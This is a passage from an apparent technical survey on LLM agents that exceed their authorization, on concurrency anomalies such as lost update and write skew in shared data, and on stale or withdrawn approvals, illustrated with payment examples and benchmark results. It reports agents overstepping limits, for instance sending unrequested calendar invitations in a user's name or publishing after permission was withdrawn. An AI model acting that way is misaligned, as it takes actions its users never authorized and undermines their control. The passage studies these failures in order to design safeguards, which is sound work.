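*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on what appears at first to be the same kind of failure. It studied agents that exceed their authority while trying to be helpful, with no attacker involved. The researchers built 648 simulated tasks in seven areas, including finance, security and office work. Each task was meant to have a permitted way to finish and several tempting shortcuts or extras that the user had not authorized.

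In one task, a user asks an agent to create a poll for scheduling a meeting, share the link, close the poll after four people have voted, and report the winning time. The scheduling service's replies include a field that recommends a calendar invitation. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything the user asked, but then also sent invitations in the user's name and saved a summary of the poll. Its final message listed both as completed.

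Cao and colleagues tested 13 models and collected 25,207 runs, including some with more elaborate agent software. With the simplest software, the six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks went beyond their authority in 43–61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick did so in only 3% of runs, but it completed just 27% of the tasks and so had few chances to overstep. The violations were usually avoidable, since in 86% of the tasks at least one run across eight models completed the task without one.

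For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, adding a separate planning stage reduced the violation rate from 61% to 8%, but the share of compliant runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

These rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, and Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. They revised each task until at least two of eight trial runs took a planned shortcut, and sent tasks that never met this threshold to human reviewers. One of the two models in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest violation rate of all 13 models, perhaps partly because the researchers had adjusted the tasks to elicit shortcuts from it. A human audit of 20 tasks found problems with the permitted path in six.

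Most of the violations involved reading more data than the task required, which may harm privacy but doesn't change a shared record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 45% of runs. It affected people or systems outside the task in 13%, and saved information or scheduled actions that would outlast the task in 15%. Those last two kinds of violation are closer to what happens when a payment agent settles an invoice and then, without asking, schedules another payment to the same supplier for next month.

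Cao and colleagues define a violation as a property of a single action, and they detect it by comparing each tool call with a list of forbidden calls for that task. A step check with the same list would have refused every violation they counted, without any memory of earlier steps. They call drift a failure of the sequence, and the temptation to commit a violation does usually come from the result of an earlier step.

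A check based only on the agent's general permissions would probably have let many of these violations through. The agent had access to the calendar tool, and sending an invitation is an ordinary use of it. This invitation was wrong because the user hadn't asked for it, and only the people who built the benchmark had a list that ruled it out. A firm would have to write such a list for every task or work out the limits from the request.

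So the study offers good evidence that agents overstep boundaries nobody told them about, but it doesn't measure how often permitted steps combine into a violation. If the firm's three payments of 2,500 were a task in this benchmark, and none of the payments was on the list of forbidden calls, the run would count as fully compliant.

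## Violations caused by several agents changing the same data

When two agents pay from the same accounts, the books can end up wrong or the combined balance can fall below the floor, even if both agents follow their instructions and both payments pass their checks. Database engineers call the two failures that matter most to the firm "lost update" and "write skew".

### Lost update

The Operations account holds 20,000. Agent A has to pay an invoice for 1,000, and agent B has to pay one for 2,000. Each agent reads the balance, subtracts its payment and writes back the result.

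| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Operations on the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 20,000 | | 20,000 |
| 2 | | Reads 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | Pays 1,000, writes 19,000 | | 19,000 |
| 4 | | Pays 2,000, writes 18,000 | 18,000 |

The suppliers have received 3,000 between them, so the account really holds 17,000, but the books show 18,000. If B writes before A, the books show 19,000. In both cases the later write erases the earlier one, as happened with the two overlapping transfers in the serializability example.

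The error also makes later checks unreliable. With 20,000 in Reserve, the recorded combined balance is 38,000, so the floor check would allow another 6,000 of payments. The firm would then hold 31,000, but the check would compute 32,000.

This failure happened because the agents wrote a new balance that they had calculated from an old one. It is easy to fix by having the payment tool take an amount and the database subtract it from the current balance, so that both subtractions take effect. Many payment tools presumably work this way already. The risk is greater for data that agents rewrite as a whole, such as a stock count in a spreadsheet or a shared document. Yang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that edit different functions in one file. Whichever agent saves last overwrites the other's work, and neither gets an error.

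### Write skew

Subtracting amounts doesn't enforce the floor. Suppose both accounts hold 20,000 again. A tries to pay one supplier 5,000 from Operations, and B tries to pay another supplier 5,000 from Reserve.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Combined balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads both accounts, computes 35,000 | | 40,000 |
| 2 | | Reads both accounts, computes 35,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | Takes 5,000 from Operations | | 35,000 |
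| 4 | | Takes 5,000 from Reserve | 30,000 |

This time the books are accurate, and neither write erased the other. But the firm holds 30,000, 2,000 below the floor. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the second check would have computed 30,000 and refused the payment.

The two agents wrote to different rows of the database, so a check for two writes to the same row would not detect the conflict, which is between reads and writes. A relied on a Reserve balance that B then changed, and B relied on an Operations balance that A had already changed. These dependencies form a loop in the graph test for serializability, so the test fails.

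That test uses only the reads, the writes and the transaction each belongs to, so it would flag this pair of payments even if nobody had written down the rule about the floor. But it can raise false alarms. If each payment had been for 1,000, the arrows would form the same loop, even though both accounts would end at 19,000, as they would if the agents had taken turns.

### What each isolation level prevents

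Databases offer several isolation levels, which differ in how strictly they separate transactions that run at the same time. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026), a study of how agents' long-term memory handles contradictory facts, lists which failures each level prevents. Its classification draws on *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson et al., 1995).

At *read committed*, a transaction reads only data that other transactions have committed, but that data may change between reads. Under *snapshot isolation*, a transaction reads all data as it stood at a single moment and cannot overwrite a row that another transaction has changed since then. *Serializable* isolation is the strictest of the three.

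Wang tested these levels on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with several writers competing for the same data:

| Level | Lost update | Read skew | Write skew | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read committed | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Snapshot isolation | Prevented | Prevented | Possible | Possible |
| Serializable | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

*Read skew* means combining figures from different moments. For example, a clerk reads a balance of 20,000 in Operations, a transfer then moves 5,000 to Reserve, and the clerk reads 25,000 there. The clerk's total is 45,000, although the two accounts held 40,000 throughout. A *phantom* is a row that appears after a transaction has searched for rows of that kind, such as a new payment to a supplier just after the transaction has added up that supplier's payments.

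Snapshot isolation prevents the lost update because both agents write to the Operations row, so the database rejects the later write. It allows the write skew because the agents write to different rows.

The same distinction affects how a firm should store its running totals. In the earlier example, two payments of 3,500 together exceed a supplier's daily limit. If the day's total is a single number that every payment must update, snapshot isolation rejects one of the payments. If each agent instead adds up the day's payments and inserts a new row, neither overwrites the other's data, so snapshot isolation allows both. Serializable isolation would reject one of the payments in this case too.

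Its drawback is that the database rejects more work. In Wang's experiment, when $w$ writers compete, the database aborts $(w-1)/w$ of them, which is half when there are two writers and seven-eighths when there are eight. The experiment used one database server, so it doesn't show how databases spread over several machines would behave.

### Why a serializable database may not help

These guarantees apply within a transaction, but an agent's read and its write are usually separate transactions. The balance lookup is one tool call and the payment is another, and each call opens and commits its own transaction. In the lost-update example, the database receives four short transactions:

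1. Read Operations for A.
2. Read Operations for B.
3. Set Operations to 19,000.
4. Set Operations to 18,000.

The four transactions don't overlap, so the run is serial and therefore serializable. The database's guarantee held for all four, but the database had no information showing that the first and third belonged together.

Sajjad Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* traces the problem to database theory's assumption that a lock or a snapshot covers everything a transaction has read until the transaction ends.

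How long an agent's reads go without such cover matters a great deal. Suppose other people and agents change the Operations balance at random moments, once a minute on average. The chance of at least one change during a gap of $t$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-t}.$$

For ordinary software that takes 10 milliseconds, this is about 0.02%. For an agent that reasons for three minutes, it is 95%.

The payment tool can prevent this write skew by rereading both balances and checking the floor in the same serializable transaction as the payment. This makes the check and write indivisible, as the induction over steps required. But it protects only the facts that the tool rereads. If an agent reads an invoice for 3,000 and a clerk then corrects it to 2,600, the floor check passes and the agent overpays by 400, unless the tool also checks that the invoice hasn't changed since the agent read it.

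The firm could instead keep one transaction open from the agent's first read to its last write. Locking the data for that long would block other payments. The database could take no locks and check for conflicts at the end, but it may then reject work that took the agent several minutes of reasoning. Yang and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on how often agents compete for the same data and whether waiting is worse than starting again.

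### Khan's measurements of stale generation

Khan models each operation by an agent in three phases. The agent reads some shared items, generates a decision, and then commits all its writes together. *Stale generation* occurs when another agent changes one of those items during the second phase. Let $r_i$ and $w_i$ be the times at which operation $i$ reads and commits. Operation $i$ is stale if a different agent's operation $j$ wrote to an item $c$ that $i$ had read, and

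$$r_i < w_j < w_i \quad\text{and}\quad x_i(c) \ne y_j(c),$$

where $x_i(c)$ is the value that $i$ read and $y_j(c)$ is the value that $j$ wrote.

In the paper's constructed example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. The user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent then books the flight for 14 June. Both schedules from the firm's accounts also fit the definition, because B acted on an Operations balance that A had changed.

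The paper includes a detector with a machine-checked proof that it flags exactly the recorded histories that fit this definition. Like the graph test, it doesn't require a statement of what anyone wanted.

Khan ran it on sessions in which GPT-4o agents worked together on three kinds of task. Each cell below shows the share of 100 sessions with at least one stale generation.

| Task | First run | Repeat run | With locking | With snapshots |
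|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents edit and review one document | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three agents handle a support ticket in turn | 35% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| One agent plans, then another carries out the plan | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

We can learn little about agents from the 100% and 1% results, because the design of the tasks nearly guarantees them. In the editing task, both agents read the document before either writes. In the planning task, the second agent starts after the first has finished. Only the ticket task leaves much to chance, and it uses a single arrangement of three agents. Khan therefore treats the figures as a test of the detector and makes no claim about how often real systems fail.

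The remaining 3% under snapshots comes from agents that read without writing. In those sessions, one agent read an early version of the ticket and handed the work on without changing any shared data. The snapshot method checked for conflicts only when an agent wrote something, so it never checked that read. A payment agent that looks up a balance and tells a colleague there is enough money could cause the same problem. Checking read-only operations as well solves it.

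Two other tests suggest that the way agents share data matters more than the model. Khan built six scenarios from public templates for multi-agent software and ran each 100 times. Stale generation never occurred in the five scenarios that had no shared data for agents to overwrite. It occurred in 90 of the 100 runs of the sixth, where three agents used a common workspace. The detector also found no cases in 600 runs from MAST, a public collection of annotated multi-agent runs. Few of those runs had agents reading and writing shared data in the required pattern, so the result is weak evidence about a firm whose agents all pay from two accounts.

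### When a stale value changes the decision

An agent may act on a stale value and still do the right thing. Khan tested this by rerunning the same task with the current value in place of the stale one. In a controlled test where the agent assigned a priority to a ticket, its decision changed in 150 of 200 cases, mostly when the two values fell on opposite sides of a decision threshold. Likewise, in the firm's case, a stale balance matters if the payment would take the true total below the floor.

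In the recorded sessions, the effect of stale data depended on the agent's role. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, the engineer's in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100, because the editor wrote its text without using what it had read. A language model judged whether these free-text decisions differed, and a human coder agreed with it in 59 of 60 sampled cases. In the editing task, only 43 of the 143 stale generations therefore affected a decision, so if a detector blocked all 143, about 70% of its interventions would be unnecessary.

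An agent that checks a balance before paying is more like the reviewer than the editor. But the recorded sessions tested only a simple kind of stale read, in which the agent saw a blank that another agent later filled in. They don't show how agents react to an outdated balance that looks normal.

### The cost of prevention

Both prevention methods worked by refusing conflicting operations. In the editing task, they refused the reviewer's write in every session. The 0% in the table is accurate, but a firm that needed the review would have to run it again.

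Locking raised the cost of the ticket task by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made little difference to the other two tasks. The cost of snapshots was mostly too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, although a more sensitive comparison found that the planning task used about 8% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

A later experiment with GPT-4o-mini is more useful for estimating extra token use, because it measured the work that agents had to repeat. Khan varied the number of agents and the number of shared items across 155 paired sessions. The percentage increase in tokens was about 1.08 times the abort rate, or roughly one repeated generation per abort. If the database rejects half of all attempts, the firm would use about 54% more tokens. That may be acceptable for payments, but the figure excludes the time suppliers and staff spend waiting.

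### Failures in released software

Khan reproduced a bug from outside the laboratory, in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow. A report from May 2026 describes a to-do list that appears while the agents work and vanishes when they finish. The application runs on LangGraph, a framework that keeps shared data under named keys and, by default, replaces a key's old value with the new one. A later step sent an update with an empty to-do field, which replaced the list without any error.

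The project already had a rule for merging the two values, and that rule preserved the list. But the rule conflicted with another component that defined the same field differently, and removing the rule brought the bug back. Even a simple fix requires every component that writes the data to combine updates in the same way.

This is good evidence that agent software silently loses shared data, but weaker evidence about concurrency. The empty update would erase the list even if the steps ran one after another, so serializable isolation wouldn't have prevented the loss. Khan classifies the bug as a lost update and doesn't claim that it meets the definition of stale generation.

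A test of Letta, a system that gives agents persistent memory, is closer to the firm's problem. Four agents shared one block of memory, and Khan simultaneously asked all four to read a plan and add a step to it. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, so an average of one per round survived. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section.

A single agent can also create a race if it requests several actions in one turn. LangGraph's standard tool executor starts such actions together, so they take effect in the order they finish. In Khan's test, the agent had to create a database, prepare it in three further steps, and then send live traffic to it. The model requested these actions in the right order, but they didn't finish in that order, and traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. The software's record still listed the results in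 the requested order, so someone reading it would find nothing wrong.

When a model requested several actions together, their order was wrong in 24 of 33 turns. The exact failure rate is unimportant because the actions and their delays were simulated. GPT-4o-mini requested several actions together in all 30 of its turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in none of its 60. Running the actions one at a time removed the error in every case.

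### Measuring the gap between check and use

Security researchers call the same gap "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU, and worry about attackers who change the data on purpose. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) made an early attempt to measure it in agents. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. They marked 56 as vulnerable because a later tool call assumes that data read by an earlier call hasn't changed.

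Three defences were tested with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The third defence merged two tool calls into one, so that the model no longer reasoned between them. In one environment, this cut the average gap between the two operations from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

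With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a change from about eight runs to about five, which could easily be chance. The starting figure of 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which make up 83% of the tasks. These figures count opportunities for harm, since a vulnerable run goes wrong only if somebody changes the data at the wrong moment.

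The shorter gap is the most convincing result. If the Operations balance changes once a minute on average, the chance of a change during the gap falls from 2.8% to about 0.1%. But shortening the gap doesn't make the operation indivisible, and an attacker who can choose the moment may need very little time. Merging calls also works only if the agent has nothing to decide between them.

### How much of the problem is concurrency?

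Yang and colleagues argue that many failures developers attribute to poor communication between agents are failures of concurrency control, the methods databases use to keep simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other. They want agent frameworks to detect conflicts and isolate agents by design, instead of relying on the agents to negotiate. They also suggest explaining the conflict to a rejected agent so that it can change its plan, because an agent told only to retry may run into the same conflict again.

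In tests of CAID, a system for coding agents, several agents scored 63.3% when they worked on separate copies of the code and merged them after a check, but 55.5% when they shared one workspace. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents helped only when they worked on separate copies.

Other parts of the case depend on how failures are classified. In MAST, 36.9% of failures fall under misalignment between agents, and Yang and colleagues attribute these to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan's detector found no stale generation in the 600 MAST runs it could process, but these were fewer than half of the runs in the public collection, and it checked mainly tool calls. Both may be right by their own definitions, because Yang and colleagues count messages as shared data. They would call it a stale read if one agent started work on a plan before another agent's correction arrived. Still,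 36.9% looks too high as an estimate of the failures that database methods could prevent, since agents can misunderstand each other even when every message arrives on time.

Yang and colleagues also argue that existing database techniques are not enough, because agents are unpredictable and redoing their work is expensive. Khan's experiments weaken this argument. Ordinary locking and conflict checks prevented nearly all stale generation once they covered the agent's whole operation, and the overhead was noticeable but bounded. Existing techniques seem to work fairly well for agents, provided that someone tells the software where the agent's transaction begins and ends.

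Their argument against merging separate copies of the data is stronger. Some systems let each agent update its own copy and merge the copies later, using rules that guarantee the copies will eventually agree. In the write-skew example, the merge would combine both payments correctly, and every copy would show 15,000 in each account, but the total of 30,000 would still be below the floor.

The paper limits its claim to agents that read or change shared data while they reason. Agents with separate inputs have less to gain, and their main problems may be poor reasoning or planning. The paper also discusses the trade-offs between correctness, speed and cost without measuring them, and leaves tests on real workloads to future research.

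## Permissions that no longer fit the action when it takes effect

A permission, like a balance, can go out of date before an agent's action takes effect. Peng and Wu give the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. The policy allows each request because 9 + 1 doesn't exceed 10. Both transfers go through, bringing the team's spending to 11 credits.

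Both permissions were valid when the policy engine issued them, and the books correctly record the 11 credits. But the first transfer used up the credit that justified the second. The system acted on a permission after the facts behind it had changed, which Peng and Wu call *stale authorization*. This resembles write skew, except that the agents may never have read the team's total, because the policy engine reads it for them. A safeguard that protects only the data an agent has read would therefore miss the conflict.

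### Policy-state serializability

Peng and Wu propose a stricter condition, *policy-state serializability*. Policy state means the facts that the rules consult, such as budgets, stock levels and approvals. A set of overlapping operations meets the condition if one can list them in an order that explains every decision. Let $r_i$ be a request and $S_i$ the policy state immediately before its place in the list. The decision must be the one that the policy $P$ gives for that state:

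$$d_i = P(r_i, S_i).$$

The state then changes by the action's effect $E$, but only if the policy allowed it:

$$S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E(S_i, r_i) & \text{if } d_i = \text{allow},\\ S_i & \text{if } d_i = \text{deny}. \end{cases}$$

Performing the operations in the order listed must produce the effects and policy state that actually resulted. If one operation finished before another began, it must also come before the other in the list.

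The two transfers fail this test because the policy would not permit both in either order. Whichever comes second starts with 10 credits already spent, so the policy would deny it.

Ordinary serializability can accept the same history if, as in the lost-update example, each check and each write is a separate database transaction. Policy-state serializability treats a check and the transfer it permits as one operation. It also forbids reordering operations in time, so a payment at noon must fit the budget left after a purchase that finished at ten. It is weaker than ordinary serializability in another respect, because it doesn't cover data that no rule uses, such as a supplier's phone number, and a lost update to that data wouldn't violate it.

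MasuGate, Peng and Wu's system for enforcing the condition, relies on the software that holds the budget to declare which shared facts each rule reads and each action changes. MasuGate keeps those facts locked from the policy decision until the transfer commits, while transfers that depend on other teams' budgets go ahead.

In the main test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Two versions of a request-time check let through 79 and 81 transfers on average. One of them used Cedar, an existing policy engine, which applied its rules correctly, but to totals that were already out of date. MasuGate committed 50 transfers and denied the other 206. Scripts made all the requests without a language model, and the size of the overspend depends on how many requests overlap. The figures therefore demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often agents would overspend.

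A single global lock also committed exactly 50, as did a transaction written by hand for this one rule. When each transfer involved 10 milliseconds of protected work, MasuGate completed 86 transfers a second, compared with 53 under the global lock. With no such work, the global lock was slightly faster. Five policy changes required edits to 4 lines of trusted code in MasuGate, compared with 22 in the handwritten transaction, because most of MasuGate's changes went into the policy text.

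A larger scripted test ran 256 purchasing workflows against shared budgets and stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit committed 71.6 of them on average, including 12.6 on stale authorizations, while MasuGate committed 70.6 on average, all valid. The toolkit's built-in limit on each agent's daily cost held in every run, because the toolkit checks and charges that budget in one step. It decided on team budgets and stock before the database writes, and in every run one team and one item exceeded their limits. This comparison within one product is probably the best evidence that joining the check to the effect is what matters.

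As with He and Yu's gate, the guarantee covers only changes that pass through MasuGate. It also depends on the budget software declaring every fact that a rule reads. Payments through an outside bank are harder because the bank can't join the firm's database transaction. Peng and Wu leave a protocol for these payments to future work.

### Approvals that take time

A human approval leaves a much longer gap before the action than an automatic check does. Suppose the firm holds 40,000 and an agent asks a manager to approve a payment of 5,500, which would leave 34,500. While she considers it, another agent pays 4,000, which needs no approval. If the 5,500 then goes out based on her approval, the firm is left with 30,500, which is below its floor.

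Rechecking the floor before the payment would prevent this, but it would waste the manager's decision. The system can instead reserve the 5,500 when the request reaches her. Other agents can then spend only 2,500 before reaching the floor, so the payment of 4,000 fails immediately and the approved payment can still go out.

Peng and Wu compared rechecking with reservations on transfers that waited one second for approval while others competed for the same budgets. Rechecking lost every pending approval, and reservations lost none. The test was designed to create this competition, so the 100% loss rate under rechecking doesn't show how often approvals would be lost in ordinary use. Reservations also slowed unrelated work under heavy load. With 64 teams, 12% of unrelated transfers finished within the second, compared with 18% under MasuGate's rechecking.

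The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber security agencies, warns about a simpler form of outdated permissions, in which a system checks permissions once, at startup, and keeps using the result. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component and uses a support agent's cached permissions to reach sensitive account functions. Checking permissions on every request would help in that case, but it wouldn't have helped the team with 9 credits, whose agents each had a fresh check.

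### One approval must cover the whole action

Budgets change through other transactions, but a person can also withdraw an approval, or approve something slightly different from what the agent does. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule for such cases called *commit-time authorization*. At the moment an effect becomes permanent, at least one complete justification must support it, consisting of:

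- an approval that is still in force and names this exact action
- the facts on which the approval depended, still true
- any required earlier steps, now complete
- a request that matches the approved target, operation and content
- a route to the action that nobody has cancelled, such as a live branch of the agent's workflow

A policy may omit the facts, the earlier steps or the route where they don't apply. The service that makes the change must check the remaining conditions in the same atomic operation as the write.

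Suppose an approver lets an agent change the status of a support ticket, then withdraws the approval before the agent acts. A common safeguard is to check that the ticket's current version matches the one the agent read. Withdrawing the approval doesn't change the ticket, so the check passes and the agent changes the status without permission.

An approval can also fail to fit the action even when nothing has changed. If approval 3 is in force but the agent's request names ticket 99, which it doesn't cover, the request is unauthorized from the start. Rechecking the approval just before the write catches this only if the check compares the request with what the approver agreed to.

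*Pooling* is harder to notice. The ticket moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 remains in force.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket version approved | 7 | 8 |
| Matches the current version, 8 | No | Yes |
| Still in force | Yes | No |

A careless check might ask whether any approval is in force, and find approval 3. It might then ask whether any approval matches the current version, and find approval 4. Both answers are correct, but no approval in force covers a change to version 8. Writing $J$ for an approval and $k$ for a condition, the careless check tests the left-hand statement below when it should test the right-hand one:

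$$\forall k\ \exists J:\ J \text{ meets } k \qquad\qquad \exists J\ \forall k:\ J \text{ meets } k.$$

The remedy is to record in every signed fact which approval it belongs to, and to reject any set of facts that mixes approvals. The rule doesn't require every approval to be valid, so the change could go ahead on approval 4 alone if that approval were still in force.

### Seventeen product advisories

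Santos-Grueiro looked for such failures in security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, three agent products that can run code on a user's computer. Seventeen advisories met criteria set in advance. In five, something changed after the approval. In one of these, a user approved a script and OpenClaw later ran a rewritten version of it. In the other twelve, the product did something the approval had never covered, even without a later change. For example, Cursor's approval dialog could hide a command's arguments from the user, and OpenClaw could treat approval of one exact command as permission to run the same program with other arguments.

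Badly recorded or badly displayed approvals were therefore the more common problem in this sample, and shortening the time between check and action would not fix them. The vendors classified four of the five as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, and none of the other twelve. But thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw, and a search for published, fixed flaws doesn't measure how often approvals fail in general. None of the seventeen involved pooling, which appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed.

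### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

An agent might avoid these failures itself if it learned of the change in time. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The prompt told each agent to make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact behind it. The agent received either no signal, a notice that this had happened, or a tool for looking up the current status.

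The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused the other runs under a cyber security filter.

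The first column makes the models look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not have discovered the change, so finishing the task necessarily counted as a violation. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change with its ordinary reading tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Gemma in 13. The notice made a large difference, and most of Qwen's remaining failures came from requesting the write before the notice could arrive. The status tool mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet.

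Telling agents about changes is therefore worthwhile, but an owner can always withdraw an approval just after the agent last looked. When the service itself checked at the moment of the write, no unauthorized change went through. This follows from the design, since the service and the scorer applied the same rule. The service also refused none of the legitimate writes in runs where nothing changed, which is more informative.

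Ordinary measures of success can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals late in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Four of the models made the unauthorized change in every unprotected run, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full credit because it checks only the final database.

### Tests with LangChain and OpenHands

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has a component that pauses an agent until a person approves its next action. It shows the person the state at the time of the request, then runs the approved action without reading the state again. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during the wait in 23 runs. LangChain carried out all 28 pending writes, while an added check refused all 28 in matching runs. The model doesn't run between the change and the write, so a more careful model would not have prevented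 this.

In another LangChain test, an approval became outdated without any outside interference. All five models asked for two changes to a ticket in a single message, and the approver agreed to both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second. LangChain still made the second change unless the added check was in place to refuse it.

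The refusal may have been wrong, since a manager who approves two edits together presumably wants both. The test's policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so any edit to the ticket cancelled the approval, even if the agent had never read the edited field. Changes to unread fields caused another three or four refusals for each model. These look like false alarms, and to avoid them someone would have to state which fields matter to each approval.

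Agents using OpenHands, an agent system for programming, had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it. After the agent had read its permission to publish to the live product, the release owner withdrew that permission. Without a check on the permission, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet still published in all 12 runs, and their code passed its tests each time. With the check, they published nothing to the live product. In 11 of the 12 runs they turned to a separate test environment, which had its own approval and was the fallback named in their instructions. Refusing an action at commit needn't end the task if an authorized alternative exists, although these agents had to be told about theirs. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

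### Honest issuers and complete policies

The proofs behind commit-time authorization assume that services issue approvals and report facts correctly. Each approval needs a unique identifier and a record of the version that was current when the approver agreed. If the approval service wrongly attached version 8 to approval 3, the pooled justification would pass as a single valid one. Signatures don't prevent this, since they prove who made a statement but not that it is true.

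NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that when agents ask for approval too often, people learn to press "allow" without thinking. Even if the approval service records that click accurately, and the approval is current, exact and in force, it may not reflect anyone's judgment.

The policy must also declare every fact that matters. Santos-Grueiro found that for 14 of the 17 advisories, any policy of the required form would have covered the fact the vendor's fix checks. The other three depended on facts that the policy's author would have had to think to include, such as the contents of an approved script.

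When different services hold the approval and the record, neither can lock the other's data. Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the approval service to issue a single-use reservation for one exact action, which the other service consumes as it writes. The reservation expires after a set time, but until then it remains valid even if the original approval is withdrawn. A longer lifetime makes the action more likely to finish in time, but also extends the period in which it can go ahead after approval is withdrawn. The prototypes that used reservations didn't meet the proofs' conditions on honest records, so the strongest theorem doesn't apply to them.

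The checks added less than a millisecond on average to a path that took about 50 milliseconds. Competition between requests had a much larger effect. When 16 requests tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the record's version had changed.

### Several actors behind one login

Checks on authority also depend on knowing who is acting, and for whom. Suppose the firm's agents and clerks all use one login, called "payments", and the log contains four entries:

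| Time | Login | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | payments | Reads the balance of Operations |
| 10:01 | payments | Enters a payment of 5,500 |
| 10:02 | payments | Approves the payment |
| 10:03 | payments | Sends 5,500 to the supplier |

Even if every entry is accurate, the entries don't show whether a second person approved the payment or the agent approved its own. They also don't show whether the same actor read the balance and sent the money.

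The floor and the supplier's daily total don't depend on who pays, so those checks still work. Per-agent spending limits and separation of duty no longer work, and neither do some detectors. Khan's definition of stale generation counts only writes by a different agent, so if every agent has the same name in the log, a detector using that definition will find nothing, however often the agents interfere with each other.

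*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways an organization can lose the link between an agent and the person responsible. The agent may act through an account that several people share or that belongs to no one. It may serve several people without recording whose task it is doing. Or the organization's identity system may never have linked the agent to an owner. Giving every agent its own login fixes the shared account, but it doesn't help when one agent works for both the owner and the purchasing manager, because the organization also needs to log the person behind each task.

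NIST reports that people often share their own passwords with agents, and that firms often run agents under an employee's local account. The log then records the agent's actions as the employee's. She can't prove that she didn't take them, and it is hard to hold her accountable for them.

The usual proposal is a credential that names both the user and the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts impersonation, in which an outside service receives only the user's identity, with delegation, in which the access token identifies both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for records of which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. It adds that credentials should be narrow in scope and should expire, and that agents should be unable to pass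 them on.

Separate identities also make it easier to withdraw authority. If agents share one key, cancelling it to stop one agent stops them all. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that records who delegated authority to whom. If one manager withdraws a delegation, a shared agent remains usable as long as another independent delegation still authorizes it.

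Even when a log names both the agent and the user, investigators may miss an attack or be unable to tell two tasks apart. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The log correctly names the trusted agent, which makes the entries look legitimate and delays discovery. If one agent handles two of the owner's requests in the same hour, all its steps carry the same two names. To separate the requests, the agent must also attach a task identifier to every call.

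Official guidance is still at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorization so that nobody can later deny it. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to that draft. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more, but doesn't yet list the practice guide that the draft describes as the goal. According to NIST's blog post, existing standards for identity and delegation already cover many of the needs.

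Those standards mostly establish who may act, and a valid identity wouldn't have stopped the team from spending 11 credits. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks both authority and spending limits. The protocol looks up an agent's authority in the same record that governs human staff, and checks at each use that the supporting evidence is fresh. It then reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the running total in one indivisible step, before issuing a single-use credential. In the team's case, the first agent's request would reserve the last credit, and the second agent would get no credential.

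## Transactions that stop halfway or run twice

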